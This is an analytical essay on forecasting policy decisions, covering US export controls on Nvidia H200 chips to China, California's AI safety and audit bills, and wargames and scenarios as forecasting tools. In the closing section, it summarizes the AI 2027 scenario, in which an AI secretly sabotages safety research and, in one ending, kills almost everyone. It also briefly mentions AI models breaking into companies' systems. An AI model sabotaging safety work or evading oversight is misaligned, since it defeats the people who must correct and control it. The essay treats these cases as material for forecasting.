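A government concerned with *relative gains* judges a deal by whether it gains more than its rival. Nvidia would earn money from selling H200s, but Chinese labs would get computing power they could not obtain at home, and some of it might serve the military. By this reasoning, Washington should refuse the sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that critics of the sales wanted to deny Chinese labs computing power to preserve the American lead.

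The opposite argument is that selling chips to China keeps it reliant on a supplier that Washington controls. If Chinese companies can buy American chips, they have less reason to buy from domestic manufacturers such as Huawei, which then have less money and experience to improve their own chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that shutting American chipmakers out would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

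Both arguments are structural, because they concern the two countries' positions and would apply under any president. Which one is stronger depends on how fast China can replace the chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban gives the United States an advantage worth 10 units a year until Chinese manufacturers catch up. Selling older chips reduces the advantage to 4 units a year but makes it last ten years. If catching up under a ban would take six years, the ban is worth 60 units and selling is worth 40. If it would take three, the ban is worth 30 and selling is better. With these payoffs, Washington should sell if doing so makes China take more than two and a half times as long to catch up.

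Smuggling weakens the case for a ban. Reuters reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people in an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips. If smuggling reduced the ban's advantage from 10 units a year to 7, the six-year case would be almost a tie, at 42 to 40.

Decent evidence suggests that Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's H200. In December 2025, people briefed on the matter said that domestic chips could not match the H200 for training models and were better suited to *inference*, or running a finished model (Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025)). Nearly a year later, the H200 still had capabilities Chinese chips lacked, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An eight-chip H200 server cost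 about three times as much on China's unofficial market as it had a year before, which also suggests buyers had no good substitute.

But officials in Washington need to know how much longer China would take to catch up if it could buy American chips than if it could not, and nobody can observe both outcomes. Analysts will recommend selling if they think the difference is large and a ban if they think it is small.

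### Ban, license, tax or allow

| Option | Relative gains | Dependence | Where Washington used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | For | Against | Blackwell chips, and the H20 for three months |
| License | For, if officials refuse most requests | For, if they approve most | H200 |
| Tax | Little help, because rich buyers still get the chips | Slightly against, because Chinese chips become relatively cheaper | H200 |
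| Allow | Against | For | Less powerful graphics cards |

A theorist could combine the two arguments and predict that Washington would sell older chips and keep back the best ones. Trump described something like this rule in November 2026, when he suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The rule excludes both a total ban and free trade, but it leaves open how old a chip must be before China can buy it. A limit just above the H20 and a limit just above the H200 would both satisfy the rule, although the second would allow China a chip almost six times as powerful.

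The tariff fits neither argument well. A simpler explanation is that the government wanted the money. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so a 25% tariff on the full value would have raised about $600 million.

The November rule is a problem for the dependence argument. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in countries such as Singapore, where data centres could buy them without a licence. Renting should keep a customer more dependent than buying, because the supplier can cut off a tenant but can't easily take back a chip it has sold. Yet the administration restricted renting and left the H200 licensing rule in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company more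 than a set amount of computing power. The relative gains argument can explain this, since the foreign data centres could offer newer chips than the H200. But the administration still had to choose that argument over the dependence argument, which it seemed to have favoured in December 2025.

### Beijing's choice

China's government could in turn let companies buy H200s freely, limit the number, discourage purchases or refuse the chips. Chinese labs would train better models with them, so relative gains favoured buying. But a government that feared dependence had reason to refuse, particularly since Washington had already shown with the H20 that it could stop supplies abruptly.

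Beijing mostly restricted purchases. In the months before Trump's announcement, it had barred technology companies and state-funded data centres from buying Nvidia chips. After the announcement, officials held emergency meetings and asked companies how many H200s they wanted. They also considered making buyers take a fixed proportion of Chinese chips with every purchase. In July 2026, according to a report cited by CNA, officials told companies they could have limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and should favour Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

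This policy makes sense given that Chinese chips lagged mainly in training. It let in some of the American chips that China couldn't replace, while protecting the market for the kinds it could make itself. An analyst with good technical information might have predicted this in December 2025, but could also have argued that China would buy freely to catch up quickly, or refuse the chips to speed up domestic development.

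Structural theory predicts the outcome better than it predicts either government's choice. If both governments care only about their relative position and agree on the facts, a sale that helps one must hurt the other, so one of them will block it. The theory therefore predicts that few chips will be sold, but not which government will stop the sales. Under Biden, Washington blocked sales of advanced chips that Chinese companies wanted. When Trump allowed sales of first the H20 and then the H200, Beijing held its companies back from buying them. Waltz thought his theory could explain recurring outcomes of this sort.

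The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the same reasoning implies that the two countries should trade almost nothing important. But CNA cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Governments can also disagree about the facts. If Washington believed that sales would hold Huawei back while Beijing believed that they would help Chinese labs more, both would approve the sales.

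### How many chips arrived

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* announced the release of previously confidential licensing records. Officials had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). Nearly a third of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. The approvals are hard to reconcile with a policy based on relative gains.

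But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". No H200 had been delivered by May. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) also described deliveries as negligible. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

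Nvidia's revenue provides a rough check on the number of chips delivered. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on the unofficial market in October 2026 but about $300,000 a year earlier, or $37,500 per chip with the rest of the server included. At that earlier price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. The true number may be higher, because Nvidia probably charged less for the chip alone, and some of the revenue may have come from related chips. Still, the estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the total would be if several companies had received 10,000 chips each. Licensed deliveries to the mainland therefore probably numbered in the tens of thousands, perhaps a tenth of what Washington had approved.

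The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $37,500 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $22.5 billion, more than nine times the quarter's licensed sales. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the estimate is too high.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had largely refused delivery before then, according to a secondhand quote in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

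### What people expected in December 2025

Nvidia told Chinese clients that it aimed to start deliveries by mid-February and to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Nvidia missed that date by months. One of Reuters' sources had warned that nothing was certain without government approval.

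Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, expected leading technology companies to "buy a lot, although in a low-key manner". He was right that they wanted the chips, but official imports stayed small. The closest prediction came from the Chinese companies themselves, which expected the authorities to review their purchases and ask what the chips were for. Beijing's case-by-case licences later required much the same.

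None of these people gave a probability, so their forecasts have no Brier score. But Nvidia's plan shows how easily a forecaster can focus on the wrong government. Both Washington and Beijing had to consent to a large shipment. A forecaster who gave each a 60% chance of consenting, and treated the decisions as independent, should have put only 36% on a large shipment. Beijing had also discouraged purchases after Washington allowed H20 sales again. That single precedent was weak evidence, but it correctly suggested that Beijing might not consent.

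### The president, his officials and Nvidia

The new president is the most obvious explanation for the change in American policy. The Biden administration banned the H200, and Trump allowed it within a year of taking office, although China was no less of a rival. But knowing that Trump was president would not have let anyone predict each step. His administration halted H20 sales, reversed that decision three months later, and tightened the rules again in November 2026.

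Trade bargaining explains some of the timing. Trump approved H200 sales after trade negotiations and a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Beijing had leverage because it could restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs. In November 2026, China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, and the wider trade truce had a deadline of 10 January (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). A structural theorist can fairly claim this explanation, because control of minerals is part of a country's position. But someone would still have to estimate how much this additional reason for selling mattered. Trade bargaining also can't easily explain why the administration issued the November rule only days before Trump met Xi again, in the same week that Trump told reporters, "I do not think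 you want to insult China just before you get there."

Nvidia's lobbying clearly had some influence. Huang had spent months pressing for the sales and had a strong personal relationship with Trump. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, the Commerce Department also shared its draft conditions with the company, which passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance (Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026)). It isn't clear whether officials adopted any of the edits. The department said that consulting licence applicants was normal and that the final conditions protected national security. Nvidia's influence had limits, since it failed to win approval for Blackwell.

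Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities were investigating over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Within five days, the administration had issued its new rule and Nvidia had confirmed that it was no longer shipping to China. The timing suggests that Huang had been holding back tighter controls, but the scandal also drew attention to smuggling, which strengthened the case for them. The National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited", so officials had been considering it before he resigned. Nvidia also had little to lose by stopping, because Beijing was letting so few chips in.

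Disagreement among officials is the best-documented explanation for the November rule. On 13 November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly blamed the Commerce Department for delaying action against Megaspeed. He said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured action for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Inside Commerce, Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

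Two days after Bessent's complaint, Commerce's export control bureau published the new rule and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Agencies do not usually say that someone else wrote their rules. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took the wording as a sign of a split and noted that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its controls.

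Allison's bargaining account fits these events well. The policy changed when different officials took over the drafting, although neither country's position had changed that week. To use this account in advance, a forecaster would have had to learn who was writing the rule, and most of the evidence became public in November, partly from officials with a reason to blame one another. Bessent also said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, although Trump had publicly approved the H200, a newer and more powerful chip, eleven months earlier. Either Bessent misspoke, or senior officials still disagreed about what the president had decided.

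## California's AI safety bills

A bill on the desk of California's governor is easier to forecast than the November chip rule, for which forecasters first had to find out which officials were writing it. One person decides by a fixed date and has only three options: sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without his signature. Lawmakers can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but they last did so in 1979, according to CalMatters (2024). Between 2024 and 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first of four prominent bills on AI safety and auditing and signed the other three.

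### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. It applied to companies that spent $100 million training an AI model or $10 million modifying one, as Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The bill would have required them to run safety tests on extremely powerful models, according to MPR News (2024), and made them liable if their models caused a catastrophe.

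Scientists, AI workers, actors and unions backed the bill, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Anthropic judged it good on balance, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it. OpenAI, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed it. Many opponents argued that the threat of liability would stifle small companies.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August with 48 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Overriding a veto would have required 54 of the 80 members, so Newsom's decision was likely to be final.

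### The odds before the veto

On 20 September, nine days before Newsom decided, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature and 6% of the bill becoming law unsigned. Two simpler questions on the same site gave a 75% chance of a veto and a 26% chance of the bill becoming law. These probabilities are close, but many of the same people probably set them, so they are little more than one forecast.

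Another Manifold market, *Will California Senate Bill 1047 be enacted before October 1, 2024?*, copied a question from Metaculus and stood at 23%. Its terms required the governor's signature, so an unsigned law would have counted as "no". The comparable price in the three-way market was 17%. The six-point gap equals the chance of an unsigned law in that market, so traders may have overlooked the wording.

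Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) ended with a forecast of 1%. But the question stayed open until the day after the veto, so its final forecast is little evidence of foresight. The closing price of a real-money contract, on which 519 people traded about $554,000 according to Struct, is also little evidence of foresight.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. A 75% forecast of a veto has a Brier score of about 0.06, far better than a forecast based on the governor's usual veto rate.

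### From 15% to 75%

People discussing the bill online at the time put that rate at about 15%. A year later, the lobbyist Chris Micheli, who keeps statistics on the legislature, reported in *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (2025) that Newsom vetoed 619 of the 4,518 bills he received from 2019 to 2023, or 13.7%. The yearly rate ranged from 8% in 2021 to 17% in 2019. In 2024, it was 16% overall but 18% for the bills he acted on after the session ended, according to CalMatters. SB 1047 was one of those late bills, so 15% was a reasonable but slightly low starting point.

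Converting 15% and 75% to *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, shows how much evidence separates them. A 15% chance is odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, and a 75% chance is odds of 0.75/0.25, or 3, which is 17 times as high. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster may multiply the odds by 17 only if the evidence was 17 times as likely to appear before a veto as before a signature. If the forecast started at 18%, the factor would be about 14.

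Four kinds of evidence might together be enough. The factors in the table are invented, but they multiply to 16.9, almost exactly the amount needed.

| Evidence | Factor | Structural? |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's noncommittal remarks | 1.5 | No |
| Opposition from national Democrats | 3 | Partly |
| Industry pressure | 2.5 | Yes |
| His national ambitions | 1.5 | Partly |

Newsom's remarks deserve the least weight because a governor who meant to sign the bill could easily have made them. Asked about the bill in May, he said that lawmakers must balance calls for regulation against the risk of overdoing it, according to KQED.

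Opposition from his own party was much more unusual. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly opposed the bill, and the California representatives Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna signed a letter urging a veto. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, points out that nearly half of the three representatives' top twenty sources of career donations were technology and software companies. If donations explain some of the party's opposition, the second and third rows partly count the same thing twice. Cutting the factor for national Democrats from 3 to 1.5 reduces the probability of a veto from 75% to 60%.

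Industry pressure is the clearest structural factor, because any governor of California has to consider companies that employ many people and pay a lot of tax. But companies also lobby against bills that governors sign. Newsom signed 18 other AI bills that year, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Pressure helps explain his vetoes only to the extent that he faced more of it over those bills than over the ones he signed.

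The governor's ambitions could have pushed him either way. A governor who may run for president needs donors and allies in Washington, but also voters, many of whom wanted AI companies regulated. A structural theorist can reasonably take into account the pressures on a politician seeking higher office, but whether a particular governor wants that office, and whose support he thinks he needs, depends on the individual.

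A forecaster could also have avoided most of the multiplication by choosing a closer comparison. If Newsom vetoed half of the bills that both large companies and senior Democrats opposed, the starting odds would be 1, and the remaining evidence would need to multiply them by only 3. But nobody seems to have counted such bills, so the forecaster would have had to guess the starting odds.

### The bill Newsom signed a year later

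In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A commenter on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* thought he was trying to please both camps by giving opponents their veto and supporters strong words about the danger. Another predicted that when the next bill came, "the people with real power will get the veto they wanted".

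Newsom signed Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and follow them, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that Wiener and his colleagues had dropped SB 1047's provision making developers liable for catastrophes. Shortly before the final votes, legislators deleted a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also raised the annual revenue above which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

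The companies also opposed the bill more quietly, complaining mostly in private about paperwork, risks to trade secrets and conflicting state laws. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Most leading developers already published much of what the bill required, though inconsistently. However, Meta launched a political fund to oppose AI regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder backed another.

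Newsom had another reason to sign, since the bill drew on a report he had commissioned from experts after the 2024 veto and rejecting it would have been awkward. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-wrote the report.

SB 53 did little to meet Newsom's main published objection to SB 1047. It still covered only companies that trained very large models and put no duties on the businesses that use them. A forecaster who took the veto message literally might have expected a second veto. The absence of SB 1047's liability provision, which Newsom's published objections had hardly mentioned, was probably a better clue that he would sign SB 53.

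Forecasters were less sure that SB 53 would become law than they should have been. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had recently left his job as a White House adviser, told Transformer he was about 75% confident that SB 53 would be law by the end of September, though that figure also had to allow for the chance that the legislature would reject it. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, which very few people had traded on, stood at 47% in June and 52% on 13 September, just after the scheduled end of the session. The question covered any California law focused on AI safety or regulation, so its probability should have been at least as high as that of SB 53 alone.

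This time, Newsom's usual veto rate was the better predictor. The table compares it with the other forecasts, using a rate of about 14% for both decisions.

| Decision | Forecast | Probability given to the actual outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | Veto rate | 14% | 0.74 |
| | Manifold | 75% | 0.06 |
| Signing of SB 53 | Veto rate | 86% | 0.02 |
| | Ball | 75% | 0.06 |
| | Manifold, on any AI safety law | 52% | 0.23 |

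The 2024 veto may have misled traders in 2025. They had some reason to consider it, since Newsom vetoed six bills in 2025 that he had vetoed before (Stocktonia, 2025). But we can't tell how often he vetoes revived bills without knowing how many he signed. Micheli told CalMatters that legislators usually try to address the governor's concerns before sending a bill back, and Wiener had spent the summer negotiating with opponents of the AI bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025).

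### The audit laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), which regulate AI auditors. Under AB 1405, auditors who check whether an AI system complies with California law must register with the state from 2029 and avoid conflicts of interest. SB 813 lets the state give the best-qualified auditors an official designation.

Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. If someone sues a company over harm caused by a model, a court may treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. That gives companies a mild incentive to be audited.

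Xinhua reported in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) that OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because it feared they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

The politics had also shifted, and a Democrat with national ambitions now had more to gain by regulating AI than he had in 2024. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real companies' systems, and both labs were slowing some of their own work. Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom ordered officials to carry them out sooner. He also asked for advice on placing auditors inside leading labs and on a government-verified "kill switch" for their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered to admit outside evaluators. By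 the end of the month, the White House had settled for a voluntary accord with the industry, which Newsom mocked in his press release *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

No market seems to have covered the two audit bills. Based on the usual signing rate, each had an 86% chance of being signed. If the decisions were independent, the chance of both being signed would be 74%, but Newsom was likely to treat the bills as a pair, so it was probably closer to 86%. In 2026, he signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026). That is a veto rate of 12%, so AI bills as a group fared about as well as other bills.

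### Does the industry get what it wants?

After the 2024 veto, Transformer concluded that Newsom had given in to technology companies. This theory of his choices is simple, and a forecaster can apply it to later bills by asking what the companies wanted.

| Bill | Industry's position | Prediction | Newsom's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Mostly opposed, with Anthropic and Musk in favour | Veto | Veto |
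| SB 53 (2025) | Quieter opposition | Veto | Signed |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | OpenAI in favour, a software trade group opposed | Unclear | Signed |
| SB 947 (2026), which stops employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people | Business lobby opposed | Veto | Signed |
| SB 690 (2026), which ends one kind of private lawsuit over website tracking | Helps businesses | Sign | Signed |

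Two of the theory's predictions were right and two were wrong, and it gives no clear prediction for the audit bills. SB 947 is a slightly unfair test because its leading opponent, CalChamber, represents business in general, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains. But a forecaster who always predicted a signature would have been wrong only about SB 1047.

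Defenders of the theory can answer that the industry got its way on SB 53 too, because legislators had removed the parts it disliked most. This answer has considerable merit, since companies can influence a bill long before it reaches the governor, and his signature may show only that they had already won concessions. But if a veto proves the industry's power and a signature proves that the bill was weak enough, no decision by the governor can count against the theory.

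A narrower, more testable version is that California will not make the leading AI developers liable for catastrophes or force them to undergo independent audits unless those developers agree. This fits all four bills on AI safety and auditing. It does not extend to every AI company, since Newsom signed a law in September 2026 that requires independent child-safety audits for companion chatbots. It is also based on decisions already made, and it does not predict which milder law the governor will sign. It would be wrong if California imposed mandatory audits over the objections of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

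2026 is Newsom's last year in office, so his successor will decide. If the governor's position matters more than the person holding it, the successor should treat a similar bill in much the same way. Past governors' veto rates give some reason to doubt this. According to Micheli's figures, Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed 26.5% of the bills he received, about twice the rate of his successor, Jerry Brown. Schwarzenegger was a Republican facing a Democratic legislature, which may explain much of the difference. Yet Pete Wilson, another Republican, vetoed 16.8%, slightly less than the 17.6% vetoed by Gray Davis, the Democrat who followed him.

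## Role-play, scenarios and AI models as forecasters

California's next governor has no record of signing or vetoing bills, so nobody can calculate a base rate from past decisions. A forecaster can instead simulate the decision by having people play the parties, writing out a scenario month by month, or having a language model stand in for the decision-makers. Researchers have tried all three methods on AI questions, but they have rarely scored the results against real decisions.

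### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

In the game Intelligence Rising, four teams compete to develop an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams may keep their actions secret. A facilitator works out the results based on the teams' political, military and cyber power, often with a dice roll. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, another roll determines whether it is safe.

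*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Many of the other games were for students or people in training.

Teams often broke into one another's systems to steal research, and a late theft could wipe out a leader's advantage. Companies told governments how much safety mattered, then often neglected it as the race tightened. In quite a few games, the side about to lose attacked the side about to win. Crises also changed the course of play. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for the computing power.

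Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team was not.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost every game and many players knew a lot about AI safety. Anyone who applied this finding to OpenAI in August 2026 would have expected it to release Astra without delay. But Astra was far less powerful than the AI at the end of the game. A session also finishes soon after deployment, so a team that waits on the last turn may lose, whereas a lab can wait a month and still sell its product. Some teams did pause earlier in the game, and the facilitators thought this often led to better outcomes.

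### Impressions and scored forecasts

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. The three facilitators designed the game and helped write the paper. They filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence from the other games comes from memory. They mostly report that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games", which a forecaster can't turn into a base rate.

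Some of the patterns also come from the rules. The designers arranged the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early. The governments' falling behind in the game is therefore only weak evidence about real governments. The facilitator's secret question about compliance may have suggested cheating to players who had not considered it.

Casting was another problem, because most players came from Europe or the United States and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The facilitators report that agreements tended to collapse when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, but this may reflect what the players thought of Republicans.

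Green's role-players, who predicted about six decisions in ten, had a much narrower task than players of Intelligence Rising. They had to settle one real dispute, and Green could compare their decision with the real one. In Intelligence Rising, players improvise years of imaginary history, which has no real outcome to compare it with, and each game reaches a different situation by its second or third turn.

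A shorter format, which wargamers call a *decision game*, would be closer to Green's. Participants spend an hour or two reading about a situation and explaining what they would do. Suppose 20 groups played the managers of the lab with the dangerous model, and 14 restricted it. That would suggest a 70% chance of restriction, though with so few groups, luck could move the figure by 20 points either way. Any mistake in the briefing would also affect all 20 groups. But the result would at least be a probability that someone could score against what the lab actually did.

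Intelligence Rising has been more useful for raising issues. Well before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, players acting as the American government pressed companies to build autonomous weapons. Some companies refused, but in quite a few games companies agreed in return for resources or favourable policy. The government players very rarely used the Defense Production Act to take control of a company, and in 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it but blacklisted Anthropic instead. An official who had played the game would have been better prepared for the dispute, but would not have known that Anthropic would refuse and OpenAI would sign.

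### What AI 2027 predicted

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. It makes separate predictions about what AI will be able to do and what people will decide. In the story, AI takes over nearly all coding in early 2027 and far surpasses the best humans at every mental task about a year later.

In the scenario, the leading American lab, a fictional company called OpenBrain, puts its best models to work on AI research. China steals one of those models, and the US government becomes more closely involved with the lab. OpenBrain's staff notice signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, but the company carries on until somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down.

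The story has two endings, one for each result of the vote. If the committee votes to race, AI eventually kills almost everyone. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer method and narrowly succeeds. Eli Lifland and his co-authors considered the race more likely. He explained in AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026) that they wanted to show what success might look like and feared that a single ending would make them seem too certain. They had also tried to write an ending with a much longer slowdown, but could not make the international politics believable.

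Lifland said the team aimed for the most likely course on major points such as timing and government involvement, then added details they knew were improbable. Suppose, he said, that something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, but over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 60%, if the months are independent. Choosing the most likely event at every step would therefore produce a misleading story without surprises, even though any particular surprise the team chose would probably not occur.

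A chain of decisions has a similar weakness. If a scenario contains five decisions and each has a 70% chance of going as described, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five do is only 17%. Scoring each decision in *AI 2027* separately makes more sense than asking whether the whole scenario is coming true.

### The authors' own grades

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. At 65%, a development predicted to take six and a half months would take ten.

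OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. One of the graders later wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as the scenario predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix real software bugs, the best score by the middle of the year was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

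The overall figure depends on how the grader combines such results. The 65% is an average over categories of predictions. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group considered less informative than measures of what AI can do.

The group also judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. This test is generous, because they were grading their own work and some of the predictions were easy. They acknowledge that their description of how labs train models was already true when published.

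Their most relevant error was to overestimate how far ahead the leading lab would be. The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the group estimated in early 2026 that the leading American lab was at most two months ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller lead gives the leader less reason to pause. A forecaster using this model and the later estimate would therefore have thought a pause less likely than one who believed the scenario, but OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in 2026.

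### The predicted choices so far

The 65% figure is based on numerical predictions about capabilities, computing power and money, so it is weak evidence about decisions. The table compares the main predicted decisions with events up to the end of November 2026.

| Predicted decision | Date in the scenario | Events by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The leading lab uses AI to speed up AI research | From 2025 | Happened, and Anthropic has since introduced a short waiting period to limit it |
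| China nationalises AI research | By late 2026 | ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba still operate as separate companies |
| China steals a leading American model | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Washington works more closely with the leading lab | Mostly 2027 | Mixed, since the Pentagon signed with OpenAI but blacklisted Anthropic |
| The leading lab ignores warning signs until a leak forces a vote | 2027 | Not yet due, though OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training after incidents in 2026 |
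| The United States and China agree on a joint AI | 2028 | Not yet due |

Only the first two decisions can be scored with any confidence. The lab's use of AI for research was a fairly safe prediction, since it was in every developer's interest. Nationalisation was much less certain. At one point, traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave it a 9% chance, and they look right so far. However, Beijing did exercise a good deal of control without ownership by telling companies how many American chips they could buy and what to use them for.

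Real labs have so far responded to danger differently from the lab in the story. OpenAI began shutting work down as soon as it learned of the Hugging Face hack, without waiting for a leak to the press. But OpenBrain faces a harder choice, because it has a far more capable AI and a Chinese rival only a few months behind. The halts of 2026 suggest that a lab will stop some work for a few weeks after an embarrassing accident, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if stopping might mean losing the race.

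FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company whose staff contributed to the scenario's timelines, had expected slower progress, partly because governments would intervene. Governments have done little so far, and Washington settled for a voluntary accord. The clearest slowdowns of 2026 came from the labs' own decisions. Progress may still prove as slow as the company expected, but because of the labs rather than governments.

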